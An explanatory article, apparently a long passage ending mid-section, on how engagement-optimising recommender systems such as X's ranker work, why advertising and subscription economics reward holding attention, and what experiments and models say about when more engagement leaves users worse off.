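# Engagement optimisation: how systems trained to hold attention choose what people see and hear

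## How does a recommender system decide what to serve next?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as posts, videos or songs, for each user of a service. Recommender systems fill the home pages of YouTube and Netflix, the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, and the automatic playlists of Spotify. They exist because these services have far more items than anyone has time for. *Awesome Twitter Algo* (Brigadir and Boykis, 2023) reports that people posted about 500 million messages a day on Twitter (now called X) in 2023. A user might look at one or two hundred of them.

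Most large services build these systems around engagement, which means measurable use such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time, listening time and return visits. Engagement optimisation means training, tuning or selecting a system to increase measured engagement. Companies use engagement as a proxy, a quantity they measure and optimise in place of what matters, because server logs do not record whether a video benefited the viewer.

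Companies mostly keep the details secret. The exception is X, which published both code and numbers in 2023 and again in 2026, so most of the figures below come from it. Other companies use much the same general method.

### What the system can observe

Explicit signals are actions a user takes deliberately to express an opinion of an item, such as pressing like, giving stars, saving a song or pressing "not interested". Implicit signals are by-products of use, such as how long a video plays, whether a listener skips a track after five seconds, and dwell time, which is how long a post stays on the screen before the user scrolls on. Replies are harder to classify. They are deliberate, but people reply both to friends and to posts that infuriate them, and a count of replies does not distinguish between the two.

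Implicit signals are useful because they are plentiful. Someone who scrolls past 200 posts in an evening may like only five, but the service can record the time spent on each one, known as dwell time. Dwell times are hard to interpret, since a long pause can come from interest, disgust or a phone left on the table. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* that optimising for such signals amplifies trashy material that people "can't help rubbernecking" even if they would never share it. Some services also survey their users, but they get far fewer answers than clicks.

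### From millions of posts to one screen

Brigadir, Boykis and others who have annotated Twitter's code describe a pipeline that most large recommenders share.

A recommender system first uses fast methods to draw up a shortlist of posts, because running a large model over every available post for every user would take too long. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find the rest, engineers have long used collaborative filtering, which finds people whose past behaviour resembles the user's and recommends what they engaged with. A newer variant represents each user and each post as an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map, and looks up the posts nearest to the user. Twitter's SimClusters component sorted accounts into communities, such as K-pop or machine learning, and recommended posts community by community. In 2023, Twitter's shortlist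 came to about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user did not follow, according to Brigadir and Boykis.

**Predicting actions.** For each candidate post, a ranking model estimates the probability that the user will take each of several actions, such as liking, replying to or sharing it. The model is trained on the service's logs, where each past showing of a post is one example. The inputs are what the service knew about the user, the author and the post. For likes, the label is 1 if the user liked the post and 0 if not. Training adjusts the model until its estimates match the logs, so that users like about 3% of the posts to which it gives a 3% chance of a like. To save computing, Twitter used a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) to cut down the shortlist, then a neural network to score the remaining posts.

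The system combines the predicted probabilities into a weighted sum, called the ranking score, and sorts the items by it. A company makes most of its choices about what its feed should favour by setting the weights, which are discussed more fully below.

Finally, other software applies rules that remove or move items. In 2023, Twitter's rules removed adult material, posts from blocked accounts and posts the user had already seen, according to *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*. Such rules also break up runs of posts by one author and make room for advertisements.

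The service records what the user did with each item and uses those records to train the next version of the model. This means the model learns outcomes only for items that the system showed. If it wrongly gives a new singer a low score, few people hear the singer, and the system collects almost no evidence to correct the mistake. Engineers therefore have the system deliberately show a few items about which the model has little information, a practice called exploration.

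### The ranking score

Written out, the score of a post for a given user is

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of that action),

where the sum runs over all the actions that the model predicts. Facebook ran a points system on the same principle from 2018. But Twitter's release of 31 March 2023 was, by Narayanan's account, the first time that a major platform had published its formula. The weights were not in the code. Twitter changed them too often for that, stored them separately and had to publish them separately.

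Twitter's recommendation algorithm gave a like a weight of 0.5, a retweet (sharing the post with one's own followers) 1.0, a click through to a profile 12.0 and a reply 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online guide to the formula, lists the same weights for likes and replies. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, equates a reply with 27 retweets, twice as many as the weights above imply. That figure most likely comes from the first version of the weights, which Twitter replaced soon after releasing the code.

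In a simplified example, two posts compete for the top of one person's feed, and only likes and replies count. The first is a photograph of a friend's new kitchen, and the model predicts a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. The second is a provocative remark about politics, with a 3% chance of each.

- Kitchen: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185
- Politics: 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.015 + 0.405 = 0.42

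The political remark scores more than twice as high as the other post, although the user is less than a third as likely to like it. The ranking depends on the ratio between the two weights, not their size. With these probabilities, the political remark comes first whenever a reply has more than 3.5 times the weight of a like. In 2023 a reply had 27 times the weight. Twitter could produce this ranking without anyone there preferring quarrels, by deciding that replies were valuable and leaving the model to find posts that get them.

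### X's published algorithm in 2026

The 2023 weights are out of date. X published a new system in January 2026 but withheld the weights, and researchers complained in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the code did little to help anyone understand the site. X (2026) gives more detail about the design in its notes to the May update. It describes a feed that mixes posts from followed accounts with posts from elsewhere and ranks them all with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the company's Grok model.

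X then published the weights on 13 August 2026, in a release that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), by the Russian technology journalist Alexander Antipov (2026), lists the main coefficients. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough whose writer traced the code with the help of AI, each request for the feed gathers a few thousand candidate posts, and the model makes about sixty predictions for each post. The system shows 35 posts but keeps the 50 best, because safety checks after the ranking will remove some.

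X has kept changing the numbers since. The last column shows them as they stood after 24 November 2026 and comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Peter Mick, who reads each release with the AI model Claude and posts summaries. The 2023 column comes from Landian News. The August column comes from Antipov, except for the figure on mutual followers, which comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. A dash means the source gives no figure.

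| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | After 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost (formerly retweet) | 1.0 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follower | – | 20 | 20 |
| Send by private message | – | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | – | 20 | 20 |
| Follow the author | – | 4 | 4 |
| Press "not interested" | – | −43.2 | −55.72 |
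| Block the author | – | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | – | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | – | −234 | −234 |

With the August weights the kitchen scores 0.10 and the political remark 0.165. The remark still wins, by a smaller margin.

Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, has explained why mutual followers get a special weight. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to get a response. The company therefore raised the value of predicted replies to friends' posts, which ranks strangers' ragebait lower by comparison. Bier put the increase at "15x" and said it had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The code adds 15 to the ordinary weight of 5, a fourfold increase, and Bier offered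 no data for the effect on ragebait. Even so, someone who ran the product has confirmed the mechanism in the worked example.

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one particular viewer will take an action, not a count of what other people have done. In August, many readers wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because the weight for a report (−234) is 468 times the size of the weight for a like (0.5). X's engineers added a comment to the code the next day to correct this. X puts the probability of a report at less than a thousandth of the probability of a like on average, so the typical report term is less than half the size of the typical like term. By Antipov's reading, the same design weakens organised mass reporting, because a report affects the ranking only if the post reached that person through the home feed, and then mainly for viewers who behave like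 the person reporting.

The system then adjusts the summed scores. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, the fourth 34%, and the multiplier never falls below 25%. These rules can change the original order. If the kitchen post comes from a followed account and the political remark is the second post in the feed from an account the user does not follow, the remark's score falls from 0.165 to 0.165 × 0.75 × 0.625, or about 0.077, which is below the kitchen post's 0.10. Another step spreads out similar posts. In August the system could also explore by lifting one little-seen post, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth or sixteenth place.

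Separate rules determine whether a post may appear at all, and they are stricter for authors the user doesn't follow. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that no longer apply once the user follows the author, so an author's followers may keep seeing posts that have disappeared from everyone else's recommendations. A spam filter's mistake does little damage when it hides a stranger's post, but more when it hides a post the user asked to receive.

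X keeps adjusting the weights. The weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October and −53.07 in early November, and has changed again since. On 19 November X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X, a post labelled as fishing for replies gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick thinks this penalty is probably live but could not confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code.

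Outsiders who study the ranker this way face limits beyond that missing switch. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that people can run the ranker outside the company. They cannot check that X's servers run the same ranker with the same settings, a doubt that readers raised at once under Slashdot's report. They also lack the users' data. Narayanan argues in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that data matters much more than code here, because two different algorithms trained on the same records will behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of records.

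### How an A/B test settles what ships

Companies decide whether a reply should have a weight of 5 or 13.5 in the formula largely by A/B test, which compares randomly assigned groups of users on different versions of the product. When an engineer proposes a new weight, model or rule, software assigns, say, 1% of users to the change and another 1% to the existing version. It usually does this by a calculation on the account number, so that each person stays in the same group. After one or more weeks, analysts compare the groups on a few chosen measures, such as time spent, days active and retention, which is the share of users who come back after a given time. Because users were assigned at random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the change.

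Large services can detect very small differences between test groups. Suppose that people use an app for an average of 30 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, and that each group has a million members. The standard error of the difference between the groups is 40 × √(2/1,000,000), or about 0.057 minutes. A difference of seven seconds a day, less than half of one per cent, is about twice the standard error and so unlikely to be due to chance. A company that runs many such tests every year and keeps the changes that increase use can alter its product greatly in steps that no single user would notice.

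Engagement thus provides both the labels the model learns from and the measure managers use to choose between versions. The choice between versions may well matter more. A team could remove likes and replies from its formula and still end up with an engagement-optimised feed if it shipped only changes that raised time spent. Conversely, a company can hold back a change that raises time spent because another measure, such as complaints or cancelled subscriptions, got worse. Which changes ship therefore depends on which measures the company tests and who has the authority to overrule the results.

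Tests can also show effects that can't be determined from the code alone. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four, but Narayanan explained that the net effect on how many people they reached could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold. A higher score changes who sees a post, and those people's reactions change its later scores. Only Twitter could know the net effect, and only if it had run a test to measure it.

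A two-week trial of a feed provides little evidence of how it affects someone over two years. On a social network, the groups being compared also affect each other, because a user whose feed prompts more replies sends some of them to people in the comparison group, whose behaviour then changes.

### From stars to seconds

What recommender systems predict has changed over the past two decades. Early systems often predicted the ratings users would give. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD-by-post business, offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' star ratings 10% more accurately than its own software did. It paid the prize in 2009. Ratings reflect considered opinions, but few people give them, and what people rate highly is not always what they choose to watch after work.

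Clicks were far more plentiful, and websites that lived on advertising optimised for them. But people click before they see the item itself, so a click measures the appeal of a headline or thumbnail, and publishers learned to make both promise more than the item delivered. In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos for the watch time they produced rather than the clicks. A viewer who opened a misleading video and left after ten seconds now counted for very little. This was an improvement, but it favoured longer videos, since a long video can collect more minutes than a short one that the viewer enjoyed just as much.

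Short-video feeds such as TikTok rely even more on viewing behaviour. TikTok fills the screen with one video at a time, so it is clear what the user is watching, and the user must either let it play or swipe it away. Within seconds, the app records whether the user finished the video, watched it twice or left at once. A new user who follows nobody and never presses like will still produce a hundred of these signals in half an hour, enough for the system to start inferring interests the user has never stated.

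X has moved in the same direction. In 2023 Narayanan credited Twitter because its formula appeared to leave out dwell time. The August 2026 weights add 0.004 to a post's score for each predicted second of dwell time. At face value, 25 seconds of expected reading adds 0.1, as much as the kitchen photograph earned from likes and replies together, although *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that the system may rescale its predictions before using them in the sum. In October Elon Musk, X's owner, said the company was developing models to predict more accurately how long people view a post and whether they read it to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). X did not explain when the models would be used in people's feeds or how much weight their predictions would have compared with likes and replies.

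## Why does it pay companies to serve what holds attention?

Most social media companies charge their users nothing and earn their money from advertisers. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, took $63.06 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 98% of its revenue, according to MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026). A company's advertising revenue is roughly

revenue = users × time per user × adverts per hour × price per advert.

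Suppose a service has 100 million daily users who each spend half an hour a day on it. It shows each user 60 adverts an hour and charges advertisers $5 per thousand adverts shown. It earns 100 million × 0.5 × 60 × $0.005, or $15 million a day. If a new ranking model adds 1% to the time people spend, which is 18 seconds each, the service earns another $150,000 a day, or about $55 million a year.

One percent of Meta's advertising revenue is about $630 million a quarter. Even adding seven seconds to a half-hour of daily use, about the smallest change that the A/B test in the previous section could detect, would bring in about $245 million a quarter. The real gain is probably smaller, because advertisers' budgets don't grow just because there is more space for adverts, and extra adverts may push prices down. But it would still be many times the cost of the team that found the change.

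Meta's accounts illustrate the formula. Meta (2026) reported that it showed 14% more adverts in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at a 12% higher average price. Together, these increases imply revenue growth of about 28%, which matches the actual growth. Daily users grew by only 3%, to 3.60 billion, so the average user saw roughly 11% more adverts. People may have spent longer on Meta's apps, seen more adverts per hour, or both. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), Meta credited its AI recommendations and advertising systems in the following quarter with helping engagement and revenue, but did not say by how much.

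Extra time on a platform is valuable to the company partly because users put up with adverts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension. Normally about one in eight items in the feed was an advert. For one group, the extension hid 82% of the adverts, which raised the time people spent on Facebook by only 6% over six weeks. A company can therefore sell adverts in most of the extra time it gains without driving many people away.

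### When users pay a subscription

A subscription service earns the same fee whether a customer watches for two hours a month or sixty, so its revenue depends on how long customers stay subscribed. If customers pay $12 a month and 4% of them cancel each month, the average customer stays for 25 months and pays $300. Reducing monthly cancellations to 3.8% raises the average total to about $316, a gain of 5%.

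Companies that sell subscriptions often make the same choices as those that sell advertising. Customers rarely cancel, and the service learns of it late, but it records what they play every day. Someone who has not opened the app for three weeks will probably cancel soon, so use is an early sign of whether people will keep paying. Both kinds of company gain from an item that brings a person back tomorrow, and both can train a recommender on plays and watch time.

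An advertising company sells more adverts when a viewer stays for a third hour in the evening, even if the viewer regrets it the next morning. A subscription company earns nothing extra from that hour and has to pay for the bandwidth. In music, it may also care which tracks cost it more in royalties. If resentment leads to cancellations, a subscription company is better off with a satisfied customer who stops at ten than a resentful one who stops at one. It also profits from people who forget to cancel a service they never use, which an advertising company cannot do. Many services, including YouTube, Spotify and Netflix, now earn money from both advertising and subscriptions.

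The Facebook trial gives some reason to doubt subscriptions, which critics of engagement optimisation often propose as the remedy. Using its results, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues simulated a Facebook that charged a fee and showed no adverts. It made about as much profit as the advertising version but left users worse off overall, because people object to paying far more than they object to adverts. When the simulation offered a choice, about 17% of users paid. However, the comparison holds the quality of the content constant, so it does little to test the critics' main complaint that selling adverts leads companies to choose worse content.

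### Why managers measure use

Even a company that wanted to put its users' long-term interests first would find it much easier to manage how much they use its service than how the service affects them. It can record billions of clicks and viewing times at almost no cost and see within days how they respond to a change. Lost sleep or a worse mood develops over months, away from the service, and has many other possible causes.

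A change might add 1% to the time users spend and make one user in 10,000 unhappy enough to quit a year later. A two-week test on a million people would easily detect the extra time but not the harm, because the hundred people who will quit would not yet have done so. The company can then adopt the change without anyone seeing the harm or having to decide that it is acceptable.

The way companies judge their staff makes this worse. *Better Feeds* (2025), a Knight-Georgetown Institute report by academics and industry veterans, says that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use, and that investors favour companies that can deliver large audiences to advertisers. It recommends that companies publish the measures they use to judge the teams that design recommenders. It also proposes holdouts, in which a company exempts a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months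 and compares them with everyone else. A holdout would have revealed the unhappy users in the example above, or at least the ones who quit.

Lawsuits can eventually make companies pay for harms that develop slowly. Meta's costs for the third quarter of 2026 included a $9.89 billion charge for an agreement with American attorneys general over teenagers' mental health, EconoTimes reported. But such charges come years after the design decisions they concern, so a manager choosing between two versions of a feed this quarter has little reason to consider them.

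### How creators adapt

Creators and publishers depend on recommenders for their audience, and many of them for their income, so they learn what the ranking rewards. YouTube shows creators a graph of when viewers stop watching each video. A creator who sees a third of the audience leave during a slow introduction will cut the introduction next time. When YouTube allowed mid-video adverts only in videos at least ten minutes long, many creators stretched their videos to just over that length. Creators who ignore such signals lose viewers to those who respond, so the supply of videos changes even if most creators never alter their style.

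A/B tests are bad at detecting how creators adapt to a new ranking. If a company tries the ranking on 1% of users, about 99% of each creator's audience still sees the old one, so the creator has no reason to change anything. Creators start to adapt after the launch, when the company has no unaffected creators left to compare them with. X's penalty for posts that fish for replies, described in the previous section, is an attempt to undo one such adaptation.

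People disagree about how much of the demand for provocative material comes from human nature and how much from the ranking. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that posts get more engagement the closer they come to breaking Facebook's rules, even when people say afterwards that they dislike the posts. He called this a "natural pattern". The Knight-Georgetown Institute's working group rejects the word "natural", because recommenders help to produce the pattern by encouraging creators to shape their posts for engagement.

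### What happens when the toxic posts disappear

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment relevant to both that dispute and what companies earn. In July 2022 the researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through adverts on Twitter, to install a browser extension. For two weeks the extension only recorded what they did. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 of them, chosen at random. The researchers did not tell them when the hiding began.

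Software scored each post or comment by estimating the share of human raters who would call it toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might drive someone out of a discussion. The extension hid everything that scored above 0.3, usually in under half a second. This removed about 7% of the posts and comments and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. The platforms' algorithms could not detect the extension and kept offering the same mix.

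| Change caused by hiding toxic text | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time per day | −1.3 minutes (−9.2%) | no clear change | −0.6 minutes (−6.8%) |
| Adverts per day | −2.3 (−27%) | −0.6 (−6%, weak evidence) | not measured |
| Opening a post's comments | −24% | −13% | not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | −30% | −25% | no clear change |

On Facebook, the number of adverts people saw fell by much more than the time they spent, because adverts sit between posts in the feed and people scrolled past a quarter fewer posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate that, at 2022 advertising prices, hiding toxic text from participants cost Facebook and Twitter about $440 in total over the six weeks. Likes, posts and reposts fell by about 10% on Facebook, but the evidence for this is weaker because the result could more easily be due to chance. On Twitter they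 showed no clear change, even though people opened fewer comment sections. The researchers suggest that people may spend time on toxic posts without wanting to endorse them in public.

They also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people, and the results partly support Zuckerberg. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, about 18% more than average. No recommender had chosen those posts and no creator was seeking an audience, so at least some of the appeal of toxic posts comes from readers' curiosity. But the ranking determines how many such posts people see, and the last row of the table suggests that users who see less toxicity write less of it.

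These results may not apply to social media users in general, because the participants were volunteers who used social media mostly on computers, and Democrats were overrepresented. When the errors are calculated more cautiously, the combined effect on engagement across the three sites is only weakly significant, although the evidence for an effect on Facebook is stronger. The experiment also did not establish that people were better off without the toxic posts. A survey at the end, which only about half of the participants answered, found no clear change in their well-being. In the separate survey experiment, people seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, but they did not ask for more to read a post with swearing.

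### Staying because everyone else does

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows why people can demand money to give up TikTok even if they don't benefit from using it. This challenges the usual economic defence of such services, which is that nobody has to use them, so people who keep doing so must benefit.

Researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would want to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The experimenters would later make some students a real offer and hold them to their answers. To leave alone while everyone else stayed, the average user wanted $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. These sums fell to $39 and $37 when students learned that the other participants at their university would also get an offer to leave. The researchers then asked about a plan under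 which all the participants at the university, including the student answering, would leave together. The average user was willing to pay $24 for such a plan for TikTok and $6 for one for Instagram.

An average TikTok user is $55 better off using the app than going without it while others stay, but $24 worse off than if nobody had it. Being left out while others stay is therefore $79 worse than being on a campus where nobody has TikTok. The equivalent figure for Instagram is $53. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do but would prefer that it did not exist. Among Instagram users who wished the app away, 76% gave fear of missing out as a reason for staying. Students who did not use TikTok were even more eager to be rid of it, and 83% of them would have paid something to make that happen.

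Only 5% of students wanted a world without Maps, the comparison app, while 57% wanted one without TikTok and 58% one without Instagram.

The size of the trap is less certain than its existence. Students on one campus share more of their social lives than most people do, and taking four weeks off with classmates differs from losing an app for good. The measures also give different results. Sixty per cent of TikTok's users put a negative value on it when asked for a price, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Some of the researchers have also founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media.

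A trapped user's minutes are worth as much to a company as anyone else's. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can therefore increase demand by making life without its product less pleasant, instead of improving the product. For example, TikTok hides video comments from people without an account, and X hides full threads from them. Notifications about what friends are doing could serve the same purpose.

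### Does competition protect users?

A company that makes its users miserable should eventually lose them to a rival or another pastime, which would give a company that looks beyond the current quarter good reason to treat its users well. There is some evidence that worse quality reduces use. In a second arm of the Facebook advertising trial, the extension replaced people's adverts with ones meant for somebody else, and the time they spent on Facebook fell by 13% over nineteen weeks. Measuring the full effect took a much longer test than the usual two weeks.

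However, retention is a good guide only to harms that make people leave. The students in the TikTok experiment were not leaving. Someone who sleeps badly after scrolling until 2 a.m. may not blame the app, and may even open it again the next night because they cannot sleep.

Advertisers might also exert pressure, since few want their brand next to abuse. Many complained after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and the price of a thousand adverts there fell from $1.75 that year to $0.68 in 2023. By 2024 it had risen to $2.23. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues take this as only a hint that toxicity does not put advertisers off for long.

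Cooper and Arnao (2025), of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, argue that the market is too concentrated for users' wishes to have much influence. A network gains value as more people join, so even users who prefer a rival's design stay where their friends are. Large platforms also have more data for targeting adverts and matching people with posts. The remaining rivals depend on advertising too, so they have the same incentives. Cooper and Arnao say companies would have to design their feeds around what users want if there were more real alternatives.

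TikTok is an obvious problem for this argument. It entered a supposedly closed market, grew very fast, and pushed YouTube and Instagram into copying its feed. Cooper and Arnao answer that TikTok competed by predicting engagement better, which helped advertisers more than users. That description is fair, but it weakens their case for competition as much as it defends it, because a successful new rival forced the big companies to change their products in ways that held attention more effectively.

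One reason, suggested by the toxic-content experiment, is that a company that removes toxic posts may lose part of its audience to competitors that don't. When the extension hid toxic posts on three sites, people spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, a rise of 22%, and most of that extra time went to other social media such as Reddit.

*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when competition helps. In the model, a dominant platform and a weaker rival each choose how much harmful content to show, meaning content that increases use but makes people worse off. Some users, called rational, take the harm into account when they choose a platform, while the rest, called naive, do not.

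In a simplified version with invented numbers, the dominant platform has 100 potential users. A mild feed keeps all of them and earns $1 per user. A harmful feed earns $1.50 per user but drives the rational ones away. If there is a rival, the platform has to make its mild feed even milder to keep the rational users, and it earns only $0.70 per user.

| Rational users | Without a rival | With a rival |
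|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | mild $100, harmful $120: chooses harmful | mild $70, harmful $120: chooses harmful |
| 50 of 100 | mild $100, harmful $75: chooses mild | mild $70, harmful $75: chooses harmful |
| 80 of 100 | mild $100, harmful $30: chooses mild | mild $70, harmful $30: chooses the milder feed |

Competition makes no difference in the first row and helps users in the last. In the middle row it hurts them, because keeping the rational users becomes too expensive, so the platform gives up on them and exploits the rest. Nobody has measured which row describes Instagram or TikTok, so we can't tell from the model whether breaking up a company such as Meta would help. But the model does show that the answer depends on how well users understand what the feed does to them, which is why Banchio and colleagues recommend combining competition policy with measures to raise awareness and limits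 on harmful content.

Bursztyn and colleagues are similarly cautious about antitrust. They write that having more, smaller platforms would not obviously weaken the trap, and that a regulator would first need to know how much users gain from each other's presence and how much that presence harms everyone else.

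## When does more engagement leave people worse off?

The usual defence of engagement optimisation is that people choose what they watch and so must benefit from it. This relies on what economists call revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they do. It has advantages over asking people. Someone can say in a survey that they want documentaries without having to watch any, and may enjoy comedies more. A company that overruled its users' choices would also have to decide for itself what was good for them.

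Inferring what people want from what they engage with fails when they do things they would rather not do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest hopes the host will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably be right to refill it.

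Kleinberg and colleagues turn this example into a mathematical model of a feed. They deliberately leave out the profit motive described in the previous section. The company in their model wants its users to be happy but can observe only what they do, so any harm comes from the company misinterpreting their behaviour.

### Two systems in one viewer

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, two systems control whether a user continues through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. Each item appeals to the impulsive system 1 with probability p, which they call the content's moreishness. If it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective system 2 decides whether to continue. The model counts only system 2's gains and losses as the user's welfare.

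In a simplified model, the user continues to another item with probability p after each one and otherwise stops, so a session averages 1/(1 − p) items. The net value of an item is what the user gets from it minus the value of spending that time elsewhere.

- Content with p = 0.5 and a net value of +1 per item gives a session of 2 items, worth +2.
- Content with p = 0.9 and a net value of −0.5 per item gives a session of 10 items, worth −5.

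A recommender trained on session length would favour the content that makes the user worse off, because that content holds the user's attention for five times as many items.

Someone who loses by every visit ought to stop visiting, and in the full model they do. The full model has three more quantities. The average value of an item is v, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q, called the span, that the user still wants more. Once that appetite has gone, further items are worth nothing to the user, but system 1 may keep the session going anyway. The averages for one visit are

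items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each line, the first term covers the part of the session the user wanted and the second covers the overrun. Using System 2, the user foresees both parts and does not open the app if welfare would be negative.

The table applies these formulas to two invented kinds of content, with W = 1 and q = 0.5. In one, the average value is 3 however moreish the content is. In the other, the average value rises with moreishness and equals 3 + 2p.

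| Moreishness (p) | Items seen per visit | Welfare if value stays at 3 | Welfare if value rises with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.88 | 9.3 | stays away | 0.2 |

When the value stays at 3, each increase in moreishness up to p = 0.8 lengthens the session and lowers welfare. At p = 0.8 engagement peaks and a visit is worth nothing to the user, so any further increase makes the user quit. A company that measured only session length would think each change had succeeded until the user left. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this explains why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

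When the value rises with moreishness, engagement and welfare rise together until p reaches 0.5. After that, engagement keeps rising while welfare falls. The proxy problem is that session length can be a good guide to welfare over only part of the range, and a system that searches for the longest sessions will go past the point where welfare starts to fall.

### When longer sessions mean happier users

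If system 1 plays no part and a company improves both the value and the span of its content, people stay longer and gain more. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove, more generally, that choosing content by engagement gives users nearly the best outcome if nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Suppose that moreishness never exceeds 0.1, average values stay within 0.1 of 3, and the best session for the user lasts two items. By their formula, choosing by engagement then lowers the user's welfare by at most about 0.74, out of around 4.

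The theory allows two explanations when the most engaging content is not the best for users. That content may be more moreish, or it may have a longer span and a lower value. The second explanation doesn't require impulsive behaviour. Suppose one video teaches someone to fix a tap and is worth 5, while a padded series keeps them watching for an average of five episodes, each worth 1.5. If the time spent on each video is worth 1, the single video leaves the viewer 4 better off and the series only 2.5, but the series gets five times the engagement.

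An A/B test that measures only session length can't tell these cases apart, because better content and more moreish content both produce longer sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues propose several ways to distinguish them:

- **Visits.** If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the content has probably become more moreish and less valuable.
- **Break reminders.** A reminder gives system 2 a chance to act. If many people leave as soon as they see one, system 1 was probably keeping them there.
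- **Autoplay.** If automatic play raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.
- **Surveys.** If moreishness exceeds span, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer. If span exceeds moreishness, it eventually rises.

Showing more suggestions on the screen helps people find something good but also makes an impulsive click more likely. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of triggering system 1, a screen with ten thumbnails has a 65% chance. In the model, a company that maximises engagement therefore tends to offer more choices than is best for users, although the paper includes an example of the opposite.

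In the model, users correctly predict how much they will overrun. People who underestimate it could keep opening an app that leaves them worse off each time, as in the illustration with the ten-item session. The model also treats the reflective system's judgement as correct by definition, which is debatable. An hour of undemanding videos may be the rest a tired person needs, even if they feel guilty about it later. Later sections describe experiments on how often people act against their own stated preferences or fail to control their use.

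Only quitting limits moreishness in this model, and it may not limit it much when rivals are also addictive. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives an invented example in which a moderately interested user has a 60% chance of opening Instagram each day. When rivals become more addictive, a user who skips Instagram for a day has only a 30% chance of opening it the next day. Instagram now loses more from each skipped day, so its most profitable response is to become more addictive too, and people end up using it more often.

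### Can users train the feed themselves?

Someone who knows that a recommender learns from behaviour could act in a way that teaches it what they really want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies how hard this is. In the model, a person's deliberate thinking (system 2) decides whether to start on a recommendation, and their impulsive thinking (system 1) decides how long to continue.

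One of his examples is a listener who wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose starting one of the singer's songs leads to ten songs of listening, and starting a calm piece leads to four. Recommending the singer then produces more listening unless the listener turns the singer down more than 60% of the time. With each refusal, the listener gives up a song they would have enjoyed and benefits only later, when the recommendations improve.

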